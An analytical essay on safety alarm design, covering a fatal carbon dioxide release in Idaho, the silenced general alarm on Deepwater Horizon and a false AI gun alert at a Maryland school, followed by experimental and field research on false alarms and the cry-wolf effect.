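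The contractor may still be right about what the rules required, since the fire code didn't define familiarity or an acceptable lockout, but a crew that complied with the rules could still be in danger. The defect caused the valves to open, and because there was no lockout, this released gas onto thirteen people. The contractor continued the corrective actions it had already promised, regardless of its view of the board's reasoning.

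### The price of a false activation

The Idaho accident was caused by a malfunction. No heat detector had signaled a fire, and the panel had not calculated that a fire was likely or that people were at risk. The accident is therefore no evidence that automated controllers exaggerate danger, but it does show that a false activation can kill. The gas would have been just as deadly if a controller had released it after overestimating the risk of fire.

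The decision to release the gas should account for the people it could kill. The system in Building 648 mainly protected equipment. The contractor put the greatest possible fire loss at just over $7.6 million, and the department required automatic suppression wherever that figure exceeded $1 million. Suppose a release into an occupied room kills one person on average, the number killed here, and the owner values a life at $10 million. Releasing the gas before people have left would then be wrong even if a fire were certain to destroy the building. This calculation leaves out anyone the fire might kill and the switchgear's role in supplying water to the safety systems of a working reactor. Once the room is empty, a release costs little more than a refill.

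False releases were also more likely because any one of the 14 detectors could start the sequence. Requiring two detectors to agree would have made false releases much rarer, but the system would have responded later to a small fire near one detector.

A draft of the EPA's report, which the board quotes, counted 63 deaths and 89 injuries since 1975 from accidents involving carbon dioxide systems. The contractor went through the deaths and objected to most of them:

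| Deaths in the EPA's draft | Number |
|---|---|
| Outside the United States and Canada | 41 |
| On ships, United States and Canada | 16 |
| Surry nuclear power station, Virginia, 1986 | 4 |
| Other deaths on land, United States and Canada | 2 |

The contractor was right about Surry, where a burst pipe scalded four workers to death and the steam set off carbon dioxide and another extinguishing gas in different parts of the plant. Leaving out ships and foreign countries is reasonable for judging American rules on land, but people on a ship are just as vulnerable to the gas. The two remaining deaths are those of the Idaho electrician and a man who was checking a system in a bus garage.

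The contractor says there are thousands of these systems, so two deaths in 24 years is a low rate. If there were 5,000, the rate would be one death per 60,000 years of operation. It is low largely because the systems seldom go off by accident while people are in the room. When one did in Idaho, the gas killed one of thirteen people and left four others unconscious. A controller that released the gas more readily would cause more deaths, even if the gas were no more dangerous.

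### When evacuation does the harm

Evacuation seems much safer than filling a room with carbon dioxide, and it is nearly always harmless for healthy office workers, but it can kill frail people. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, the authorities moved patients and elderly residents out of nearby hospitals and nursing homes, and some died during the journey or soon afterwards.

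The same comparison applies to evacuating a nursing home. Suppose it has 100 residents, of whom 5 would normally die in the next three months, and a hurried move, with long bus journeys and carers who don't know them, raises that to 12. If the hazard would kill one resident, moving everyone would cause seven extra deaths to prevent one. But a controller that overestimated the hazard tenfold would predict ten deaths from staying and order the evacuation.

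Counting deaths can mislead even when the estimate is accurate, because it ignores how much longer each person would have lived. Low doses of radiation mainly cause cancers that appear years later, and many people in their eighties will die of something else first. If each of the seven residents who died in the move would otherwise have lived three more years, they lost 21 years of life in total. Ten later cancers that each shortened a life by six months would add up to only five years. In a home full of children, the cancers could easily take more years of life than the move, so one threshold for every building in a zone is bound to be wrong for some of them.

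If a week's preparation cut the extra deaths from seven to two, waiting would be better as long as the hazard killed fewer than five residents during that week. Such a delay suits a slow hazard like low-level radiation but would be disastrous with chlorine gas outside.

Measuring the harm of a real evacuation is hard. After an earthquake, deaths may also rise because of cold, building damage or missing staff, so comparing death rates before and after would overstate the harm of the move. A better comparison would use similar homes in the same area that did not evacuate, although those homes may have had healthier residents or more staff.

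### Delays, lockouts and other gases

A delay before the release gives people time to leave but also lets the fire grow. Fire engineers often assume that a fire's heat output rises with the square of time. On that assumption, a fire detected after two minutes will be giving off about twice as much heat 55 seconds later. Such a delay may be acceptable for switchgear, but it would be a serious handicap in an aluminium rolling mill, where the EPA reports about one fire a week in a typical plant and many systems start discharging within 5 seconds. A delay is also useless without an independent alarm, which is why 25 seconds were wasted in Idaho.

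A lockout removes the danger of an accidental release almost completely, but leaves the building without automatic suppression. For a short job, this adds little risk. If Building 648 had a serious fire once a century, the chance of one during an eight-hour lockout would be about 1 in 110,000, and the expected loss about $70. Even if the work made a fire ten times as likely, the expected loss would be only $700. In Idaho the added loss was even lower, because the crew had already disabled the automatic release in software. The greater risk is that someone forgets to reconnect the gas and the next fire burns unchecked. The board therefore wanted lockable devices that the panel would monitor.

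Replacing the carbon dioxide solves the problem permanently, but every alternative has drawbacks. When engineers upgraded Building 648 in 1997, they considered water, but maintenance staff worried that sprinklers might go off by accident while they worked on electrical equipment. The department had banned new systems that used halon, a gas that damages the ozone layer. The engineers kept carbon dioxide on the main floor and removed it from the basement, where the way out was longer, leaving water to protect the cables there.

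Nitrogen is not poisonous in the way carbon dioxide is, but it has to displace more oxygen to put out a fire. By the EPA's figures, putting out an ethanol fire takes 0.86 litres of nitrogen for each litre of air, or 0.48 litres of carbon dioxide. The nitrogen leaves about 11 per cent oxygen in the room, compared with 14 per cent for carbon dioxide, so people still have to get out. Adding a little carbon dioxide, under 4 per cent of the air, may help them by increasing their breathing and blood flow to the brain. Nitrogen also needs far more storage space, because it doesn't turn to liquid in a cylinder at room temperature. If the cylinders hold too little, the fire can keep burning.

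## Deepwater Horizon and a Maryland school: a silenced alarm and a cancelled one

At the Idaho laboratory, nobody could stop the gas once the release sequence had started. One remedy is to have a person check whether the danger is real before the protective action begins. On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010, the person in that role did not sound the general alarm until the rig was exploding. At a Maryland school in 2025, staff cancelled a false alert within about two minutes, but armed police still came.

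### Detecting gas, displaying it and sounding the alarm

Deepwater Horizon was working on a BP well about 40 miles off Louisiana when oil and gas burst out of the well at about 9:50 p.m. on 20 April 2010. The gas ignited, and 11 of the 126 people on board died.

When a gas detector on the rig sensed gas, it normally set off a light and a sound at control panels on the bridge, at the driller's workstation and in the engine control room. Whoever was on watch acknowledged the alarm and sent somebody to look. The general alarm, which sent everyone on board to their emergency stations, sounded only if a person activated it, according to the US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). The crew could also set a detector to "inhibited", so that the panel still showed gas but made no sound.

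Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators in July 2010 that the general alarm was "inhibited". He said the managers did not want false alarms to wake people "at three o'clock in the morning" (Claims Journal, 2010). According to Truthdig's *Alarms Were Disabled on Doomed Oil Rig*, he had noticed the setting about a year before he testified and asked about it. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the detectors worked and that a person on the bridge controlled the general alarm.

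Both accounts can be true. "Disabled" is too strong a word for the general alarm, which worked when the officer on watch eventually sounded it. The rig lacked an automatic link from the detectors to the alarm. In *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, the trade site gCaptain defends inhibiting some detectors, since steam from a shower can set off a smoke sensor in a cabin. Its account implies that the other detectors could trigger the general alarm by themselves, whereas the US Coast Guard describes an alarm that a person always had to sound.

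Transocean's claim about the detectors is only partly right. Seven months before the accident, an audit for BP found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The panel in the drillers' cabin showed so many faults and overrides that the system didn't work, and the two drillers on duty hadn't noticed. But on the night of the blowout, detectors sensed the gas and the bridge panel showed it.

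### On the bridge

The standard procedure required the officer on watch to sound the general alarm once two gas detectors had gone off. Alarms came in from the drill floor and from the shaker house, where the crew clean the drilling mud. A colleague turned a camera towards the drill floor and saw mud spraying onto it. Someone on the drill floor then phoned to report a "well control situation", and the first explosion followed immediately. More gas alarms went off, and someone in the engine control room phoned to ask what was happening. A second, more violent explosion cut the power.

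The officer did not sound the general alarm until the explosions. Asked why, she said, "It was a lot to take in. There was a lot going on." The US Coast Guard concludes that the number of alarms probably overwhelmed the bridge crew. So the inhibited detectors don't explain the delay, since the bridge had more than enough warning. Someone who can easily check a single alarm on a quiet night may be unable to cope with the dozen that a real blowout sets off at once.

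It was also unclear who should act. The rig's operations manual made the offshore installation manager responsible for sounding the general alarm during an oil or gas escape, but he was in his cabin. The captain asked him for permission to disconnect the rig from the well, although another crew member had already pressed the disconnect button, which had no effect because there was no hydraulic power. The chief engineer said in a statement that he heard the captain screaming at the officer on watch for sending a distress call. If so, an officer on this bridge had reason to hesitate before raising an alarm.

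The same officer could have stopped the engines. Gas detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes sounded an alarm on the bridge but did not shut anything down. The investigators think stopping the engines at the first sign of gas might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. But the engines also powered the thrusters that held the rig in place. Without the thrusters, the rig could have drifted and damaged its connection to the well.

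Stopping the engines therefore took judgement, and the officer had no procedure or training for it. A controller could have followed the procedure for sounding the general alarm, which took almost no judgement because it only required counting to two.

### Whether an earlier alarm would have helped

It is uncertain whether an earlier general alarm would have saved any of the 11 people who died. Witnesses last saw seven of them on or near the drill floor, and investigators believe that the explosions killed the people there. The drilling crew had already reported the blowout and were trying to control it. In emergency drills, they almost always assembled on the drill floor, so the alarm might not have made them leave.

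The other four were in the mud pump room, and a warning may have helped them more. But the gas alarms and the first explosion both came at about 9:50 p.m., so they might have had very little time to get out.

An earlier alarm could have harmed as well as helped people elsewhere on the rig. If it had sounded a few minutes earlier, more people might have been in the galley, where one of the indoor assembly points was. A crane operator who went there after the explosions found that it had completely collapsed.

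### An alert at Kenwood High School

The controller at the Maryland school was Omnilert, a trained model that searches images from school cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools bought it in 2023 on a three-year contract worth $2.6 million, and it now covers about 9,500 cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner.

An alert goes to the principal, safety staff in the building, and the school system's central safety office. Trained staff in that office look at the image and either validate or cancel the alert. They notify the police if they validate it and take no further action if they cancel it, according to a joint statement published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025).

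On 20 October 2025, the system flagged a 16-year-old student who was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice. School officials gave this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports it to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | Police arrive, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

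The student said that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him, finding only a crisp bag (Griffin, 2025).

The correction was issued quickly, but the principal hadn't seen it and raised the alarm 11 minutes later. The police arrived six minutes after that.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation also came as a text, and a new text can be easy to overlook while zooming in on a phone screen. The principal tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the grounds. Examining the picture closely, as a human checker should, probably made the message easier to miss.

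### Findings and allegations

The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, which held an object near his hip or pocket, and not to the crisp bag alone. A spokesperson for Omnilert instead emphasised the lighting and other problems with the image, saying they made the bag look like a gun. The student disagreed when the police showed him the picture.

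Complaints to the inspector general also alleged that the software targets students of colour. The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Baltimore Banner gives as one reason that the software doesn't consider race or gender. That is weak evidence on its own, because an image model can make more mistakes with some groups than others without being given anyone's race. Comparing false alert rates across groups of students would be a better test. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which findings about the software can't show.

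Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but they couldn't confirm it because nobody produced attendance logs. They recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The school system says it will adopt the recommendations, and it retrained administrators and police in November.

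Safety office staff judged the image correctly, but the officers didn't learn of this in time. Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent of them required a call to the police, so even a new alert was weak evidence of a gun, and a cancelled one was weaker still. This low rate doesn't show that the software is overcautious, because an alert is only a request for staff to look at a picture. But the officers were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", and they had no reason to doubt the report unless somebody told them that it came from software that had analysed one image.

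### Two ways to connect a person to an alarm

Both systems can be broken down into the same five steps:

| Step | Deepwater Horizon | Kenwood High School |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Several detectors sensed real gas | The software mistook a harmless object for a gun |
| Human check | Bridge officers saw the alarms and looked at a camera | Safety staff judged the image correctly |
| Authority | Unclear whether the officer on watch or the installation manager should act | Safety staff could cancel the alert, but the principal could still call for police |
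| Message | The general alarm sounded only with the explosions | The principal missed the cancellation |
| Response | The crew began to evacuate after the explosions | Armed police confronted a student |

The rig's general alarm resembled a shutdown system in which two sensors must agree, with a person as the second sensor. This arrangement prevents false alarms but causes more real emergencies to be missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detectors miss 1 per cent of gas releases and the officer fails to act in time on 10 per cent of real alarms. About 11 per cent of releases would then go without a timely alarm. Perfect detectors would only reduce that to 10 per cent, so it would be better to help the officer or to stop relying on an officer to sound the alarm.

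The school's written procedure also required the software and the safety staff to agree before anybody called the police, but in practice other people who received the alert could start a police response. The system therefore worked more like one in which any sensor can shut down the plant. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. Even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of overlooking a cancellation and sending officers, 5,000 cancelled alerts would lead to seven or eight needless armed responses. Sending alerts to fewer people would reduce that number in proportion.

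### When a check is worth the delay

Checking an alarm takes time, and the checker may get it wrong. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, C the cost of responding to a false one, and H the extra harm that the check causes in a real emergency through delay or error. If the checker stops every false alarm, the check saves (1 − p) × C per alarm on average and costs p × H. It is worth having when

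H / C < (1 − p) / p

If 1 alarm in 100 is real, the check is worthwhile as long as H is less than 99 times C.

On the rig, C was mostly lost sleep. Waking 126 people for half an hour each takes 63 hours of sleep. Suppose that checking first delays the general alarm in a real blowout, causing an extra 0.1 deaths on average, and that each death loses 350,000 hours of life, as in the Idaho example. H is then 35,000 hours, about 560 times C, so an automatic alarm would be better if more than about 1 alarm in 560 was real. The 0.1 figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out tired people's mistakes and the slower response of people who have stopped trusting the alarm. But it suggests that sparing the crew's sleep was a poor reason to have a person check before the general alarm sounded, unless false alarms were extremely common.

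A needless armed response is much worse than a lost half-hour of sleep. Officers may shoot someone, and the Kenwood student is now in therapy, according to his grandfather. That makes checking an alarm first more valuable at a school. But if someone is about to start shooting, a two-minute delay could be deadly.

The Kenwood timeline suggests a way to avoid most of that delay. The police arrived six minutes after the principal raised the alarm. If they had set off when the software sent its alert, they would have arrived at about 7:10 p.m., four minutes after the staff cancelled the alert. The school could therefore have called the police immediately and turned them back before they reached the student.

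This works only if the cancellation reliably reaches officers in their cars. WMAR reports that the inspector general found the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved. This approach would also send police towards schools thousands of times for alerts that staff would nearly always cancel. Until those problems are solved, it makes more sense to wait for staff to validate an alert.

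### What happens if nobody acts

On Deepwater Horizon, the general alarm stayed silent unless the officer on watch sounded it. A timer could instead sound it automatically if, for example, the bridge didn't cancel within 30 seconds of one detector sensing gas. If a second detector sensed gas, the alarm would sound at once, as the rig's procedure required. False alarms from a shower or a welder's torch would then seldom wake anyone, and the crew would be warned of a blowout even if the officer was too overwhelmed to act.

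Some building fire alarms already use a timer like this. Its main weakness is that staff who get many false alarms may start cancelling them without checking. The system should therefore let staff cancel the alarm only for the detector they have checked, so that gas reaching another detector still raises the alarm.

At the school, the cancellation should have changed the alert itself. Instead, the principal had to notice a separate text message while studying a video. If the video page had updated to show "cancelled" across the student's picture, zooming in would have made the word harder to miss.

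## Experiments and field data on how people respond after false alarms

Deepwater Horizon's general alarm never sounded automatically, reportedly because managers didn't want false alarms to wake the crew. If false alarms had woken them often, some might have started ignoring the alarm. This cry-wolf effect can undo the benefit of a cautious controller, because an alarm protects only the people who respond to it. Laboratory experiments often find the effect, but its strength varies greatly with the task. Field evidence is mixed. One large analysis links false tornado warnings to more deaths, though later surveys partly contradict it. Air-traffic controllers seem to keep answering real alerts even when nearly half of their alerts are false.

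### Compliance and reliance

People can trust an alarm in two ways. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act on an alert, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert. For example, a chemist complies by leaving when the horn sounds, and relies on the alarm by working all morning without glancing at the gas display.

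Whether people comply with an alarm should depend on the share of alarms that are real, and whether they rely on silence should depend on the share of silences that are safe. False alarms lower the first share but not the second, while misses mainly lower the second. In theory, then, extra false alarms should weaken compliance without affecting reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students who had two jobs at once. They used a joystick to follow a drifting target, and they pressed a key whenever a gauge, which the researchers had deliberately made hard to read, left its safe range. The gauge did so in half of 80 trials, each 30 seconds long. One group had no help and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The remaining two groups had alerts that were wrong in 40 per cent of trials, and knew which kind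 of error to expect:

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with an alert | 40 | 8 |
| Failures without an alert | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Safe and silent | 8 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that were real | 56% | 100% |
| Share of silences that were safe | 100% | 56% |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did not need to watch the gauge while the aid was silent, because silence always meant safety. But even before any alert, they followed the target much less accurately than students with the perfect aid, so they were probably watching the gauge anyway. They were also worse at judging the gauge than students with the miss-prone aid or no aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses damage only reliance. They also cite an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on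 Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, in which eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms led pilots to look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

The students may have relied less on the aid for another reason. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who expected an alert within seconds had good reason to read the gauge in advance. People who work with a gas alarm don't have that reason, because the alarm is silent nearly all the time. Each group also had only eight students.

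The students rarely ignored real alerts. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid responded to 93 per cent of them, compared with 96 per cent for those with the perfect aid, and to 35 per cent of the false ones. They could be selective because they had at least 18 seconds to check the gauge themselves. The false alarms mostly took up their attention and led to mistaken responses. Someone at a laboratory bench who hears a gas alarm usually can't check it by looking.

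### Matching the odds

When alarms interrupt demanding work, many people respond to about the share of them they expect to be real. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a difficult task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. The others answered all of the alarms or none.

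Matching, or answering alarms at the rate at which they are real, is a poor strategy. If 75 per cent of alarms are real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, answering every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time. Answering a random 75 per cent of them is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), because it means answering some false alarms and ignoring some real ones.

Matching is far worse when real emergencies are rare and severe. In the earlier example of a leak detector whose alarms are false 99 times in 100, obeying every alarm led to a loss of 10,598 units, and ignoring every alarm led to a loss of 50,000. People who matched would leave for about one alarm in 100 and lose about 49,600 units, so the detector would be almost worthless.

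The least reliable alarms in this experiment were real a quarter of the time, and nobody has shown that people match their response rate to an alarm's reliability when real alarms are rarer than that. But an engineer who sets a low threshold assuming everyone will obey the alarm is relying on behaviour that most of these students didn't show.

### False warnings on the road

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found that drivers got no benefit from warnings that were right 80 per cent of the time. They showed 48 licensed drivers dashcam clips lasting up to five seconds, half of which contained a hazard, and drivers pressed a key as soon as they saw one. Beeps sounded in half of the clips. In one group, 80 per cent of the beeps coincided with a hazard, and in the other, 50 per cent did.

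At 50 per cent the beeps carried no information, so drivers were right to ignore them. At 80 per cent they were informative, but drivers still spotted hazards no faster or more accurately than without beeps. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured no effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, by contrast, the 46 drivers responded faster with beeps, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared. Every clip contained a hazard, so there were no false alarms, but a fifth of the clips in the warning session had no beeps. The result fits the idea that people tolerate misses better than false alarms, but hazards were also twice as common as in the later experiment, which could have changed how drivers used the beeps. Drivers in the later experiment were also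 right about 93 per cent of the time, which left little room for a warning to help.

In clips without a hazard, drivers who heard a false warning were quicker to answer that there was nothing there. The sound had some effect on them, so it is slightly too strong to say they ignored it.

A single false alarm can slow people's response to the next real one if it comes first. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) had 80 people drive on a simulated motorway for about half an hour. Each driver received three warnings to make way for an emergency vehicle, one of them false. Drivers whose first warning was real held up the first real emergency vehicle by 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those whose first warning was false.

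By the third warning, the groups no longer differed significantly, and both had delays of just under 4 seconds. One real warning had apparently reversed much of the effect of the false alarms, although those drivers may just have learnt what the message meant. Drivers also responded faster to spoken warnings, with an average delay of 3.4 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for visual ones.

These results support running a new gas detector for several weeks before connecting it to the horn. Installers could find and fix the most common causes of false alarms before the occupants form an opinion of the detector.

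### Stated trust and actual behaviour

If a safety manager asks staff whether they still trust an alarm, their answers may not predict what they will do. In Holland, Perry and Neyedli's *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), 80 online participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated aid's answer and could then change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest.

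People switched to the aid's answer more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse, but trust ratings hardly changed in either group. The changes in switching were modest. The difference between the two groups' trends was statistically significant, though neither trend was significant on its own.

Wiczorek and Meyer had volunteers sort pictures of products using cues from an automated system, and also asked how much they trusted the system. People who trusted it more after training later relied on it somewhat more when it indicated that a product was intact. But trust did not predict whether they followed its cues to reject a product, and confidence in their own ability predicted neither response. Measuring how quickly a building empties each time its alarm sounds would be a better check than asking about trust.

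### Tornado warnings and casualties

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms, and the share varies from place to place, so researchers can compare casualties in areas with higher and lower shares. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2004. Allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

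The effect is large, but the analysis measured casualties, not whether people took shelter. Another difference between the areas could explain it. For example, forecasters may issue more false warnings where storms are hard to interpret, and their correct warnings there may also be less precise.

Later surveys that asked people what they do had mixed results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States. Residents' beliefs about the share of false alarms were unrelated to the real share in their county, and the real share didn't predict whether they took protective action. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, also found that people misjudged the local share, but people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

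False alarms could change the behaviour even of people who don't know how common they are. Holland and colleagues' participants did something similar, adjusting their use of the aid without reporting any change in trust. Survey respondents may also misremember or exaggerate what they did. The tornado evidence is therefore consistent with a real cry-wolf effect, but doesn't establish one.

Even an effect as large as Simmons and Sutter estimate wouldn't necessarily mean that forecasters should warn less. Suppose that forecasters now warn of every tornado, and that a higher threshold would cut deaths per warned tornado by 20 per cent because people would take warnings more seriously. Suppose also that a tornado without a warning kills twice as many people as one with a warning does now. The higher threshold would then increase total deaths if it left more than one tornado in six without a warning.

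### Air-traffic controllers

Human air-traffic controllers get an alert when software predicts that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 of these alerts at American control centres. Overall, 45 per cent were false, and the share at individual centres ranged from 28 to 58 per cent.

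Air traffic controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. But there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real, or that they responded more slowly than controllers elsewhere. In many cases the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

Air-traffic controllers' work explains much of this. They watch the same aircraft on radar that the software is tracking, so they can judge an alert within seconds and often don't need it. They are also highly trained, and more than half of their alerts are real. The study is good evidence that false alarms needn't make experts careless when they can see the danger for themselves, but much weaker evidence about how a gas alarm affects a chemist who can't see any gas and has never known the alarm to be right.

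### Telling people how reliable the alarm is

An obvious remedy when people misjudge an alarm's reliability is to tell them how reliable it is. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tried this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, with 70 adults who searched sonar images for naval mines. An automated aid drew a box around anything that looked like a mine. The aid had two settings, both of which were right in 83 per cent of images. One raised a false alarm in 12 per cent of the images without a mine and missed 22 per cent of the mines. The other raised twice as many false alarms but missed 10 per cent of the mines. The researchers told half of the participants the false alarm rate before they used each setting.

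Participants who knew the rate trusted the aid more and were about equally willing to report a mine on both settings. Those who didn't know it reported mines more readily when the aid drew more boxes, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. But knowing the rate didn't help participants distinguish mines from rocks. They were right 81 or 82 per cent of the time with the aid, and 84 per cent without it after some practice. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment also knew what errors to expect, and still did worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with no aid.

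For a rare danger like a gas leak, telling people the false alarm rate could even mislead them. They might trust the detector too much if told that it wrongly alarms on 1 per cent of safe checks, or stay at their benches if told that 99 per cent of its alarms are false. A better notice would also explain why people should still leave when nearly every alarm is false. None of these experiments tested such a notice.

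### Showing a probability

A controller could show the probability of danger instead of sounding a yes-or-no alarm. People could then take a strong warning more seriously than a weak one. But research on hospital care suggests that people may give a displayed percentage too much weight.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant looked at vital signs and laboratory results for ten patients and rated, from 0 to 10, their concern that each patient would need emergency care. For some patients, they also saw an AI model's prediction as a percentage, its notes about the relevant data, or both.

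Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100 per cent. The second figure may mean that errors more than doubled, since the share of correct answers can't fall by more than 100 per cent. The notes made little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

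Unlike people who ignore alarms, these participants trusted the AI too much and accepted a wrong number from it despite good evidence to the contrary. Ten patients may have been too few for them to learn when to doubt the AI. A longer trial might have made them more sceptical, or even too sceptical.

A probability display is useful only if it is well calibrated. If a controller shows 50 per cent when the true chance of a leak is 1 per cent, a safety officer who might otherwise have noticed a faulty sensor could defer to the number. Even a correct "1 per cent" could do harm if displayed in the laboratory, because people might take it as permission to stay. It makes more sense to give the occupants an instruction and give the probability to whoever decides how far to extend the evacuation.

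### Graded alarms

Graded alarms use a few levels, each with its own response. Georgia Tech's gas monitors, for example, have two set points. Song and Wolfe cite a simulator study in which drivers trusted graded warnings more than single-stage ones and responded inappropriately less often. However, the drivers were distracted and the only danger was a braking car ahead, which is simpler than most industrial emergencies.

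The arithmetic favours grading more clearly than the experiments do. Suppose that the detector in the earlier example could sort its 10,098 alarms by the strength of the reading, with these invented results:

| | Real leaks | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reading | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| Weak reading | 19 | 9,799 | 0.19% |

A weak reading falls just short of the example's 0.2 per cent threshold for leaving. Staff could evacuate for a strong reading and check a weak one remotely or with a second sensor. If each check costs a tenth of an evacuation and finds 16 of the 19 leaks in time, the total cost falls from 10,598 units to about 3,300. The occupants would leave 296 times instead of 10,098, and about a third of the 296 evacuations would be for a real leak.

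This doesn't get rid of the cry-wolf effect, because somebody still has to check 9,818 weak readings and will find a leak in only 19 of them. But it's easier to train, rotate and supervise a few checkers than to keep everyone in a building responsive to an alarm that is nearly always false.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest a similar division of work, in which people follow the alerts that are likely to be right and judge the doubtful ones themselves. In a more advanced version, the system would act by itself when it was certain and otherwise involve a person. That would suit closing a gas valve better than releasing carbon dioxide, which could kill everyone in the room if the system was certain but wrong.

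### Feedback after each event

Feedback has the best experimental support of these remedies. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, half of the 80 students learnt after every decision whether they had been right. The percentages below convert the study's sensitivity scores into shares of correct decisions, assuming that people leaned neither towards accepting nor towards rejecting products:

| | Better system | Worse system |
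|---|---|---|
| System alone | 90% | 70% |
| Person alone | 81% | 81% |
| Together, without feedback | 84% | 79% |
| Together, with feedback | 89% | 79% |

Without feedback, people with the better system did not do significantly better than people working alone. With feedback, they followed its advice more and were nearly as accurate as the system, but they would have done slightly better by always following it. Feedback had no significant effect on trust in Wiczorek and Meyer's results, although they write in their abstract that it raised trust.

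Feedback didn't help people who had the worse system. They took some of its bad advice and ended up less accurate than they were alone. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an automated aid as a teammate, and therefore give it some weight however poor it is while also wanting to contribute themselves. (Even the worse system could in principle have raised accuracy to about 84 per cent, if its errors were unrelated to the person's own and people gave its advice the right weight.)

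These students got feedback on 200 decisions in a single session, whereas people who leave a building after a gas alarm may hear only that it is safe to return. An all-clear would be more useful if it gave the cause, such as a technician releasing a trace of gas while changing a cylinder. Song and Wolfe cite research in which drivers kept more trust in unnecessary warnings that had an understandable cause than in those with no apparent cause. Naming the cause would also help engineers distinguish faulty sensors from small but real leaks.

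### From an hour of alarms to one or two a year

The experiments differ from a laboratory building in both the number of alarms and the share that are real:

| Setting | Alarms per person | Share real |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false-alarm-prone aid | 72 in 40 minutes | 56% |
| Knocton and colleagues | 45 or 57 per 100 images | 87% or 79% |
| Song and Wolfe, later experiment | 100 in one session | 80% or 50% |
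| Weibull and colleagues | 3 in half an hour | 67% |
| Gas detector in the example | perhaps 2 a year | 1% |

These differences have opposite effects. Song and Wolfe suspect that people stop listening after a certain number of false alarms in a session, and that this number is below 20. A chemist who hears two alarms a year would take ten years to hear 20, with months in between to forget the annoyance. That suggests the experiments exaggerate the cry-wolf effect.

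But the drivers in the motorway study soon received a real warning, which seems to have restored much of their responsiveness, while a chemist may never hear a real alarm. If each alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real, someone who hears two a year for 30 years has a 55 per cent chance of never hearing a real one (0.99⁶⁰). Most staff would then come to believe from long experience that the alarm means nothing, an effect that a one-hour experiment cannot reproduce.

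Song and Wolfe's drivers also had nothing to do except look for hazards, and they knew that one would appear in about half of the clips. A chemist in the middle of a delicate reaction isn't expecting a leak and may lose a day's work by walking out. But a chemist who ignores a warning risks being poisoned, while the students risked only a few points or a small bonus.

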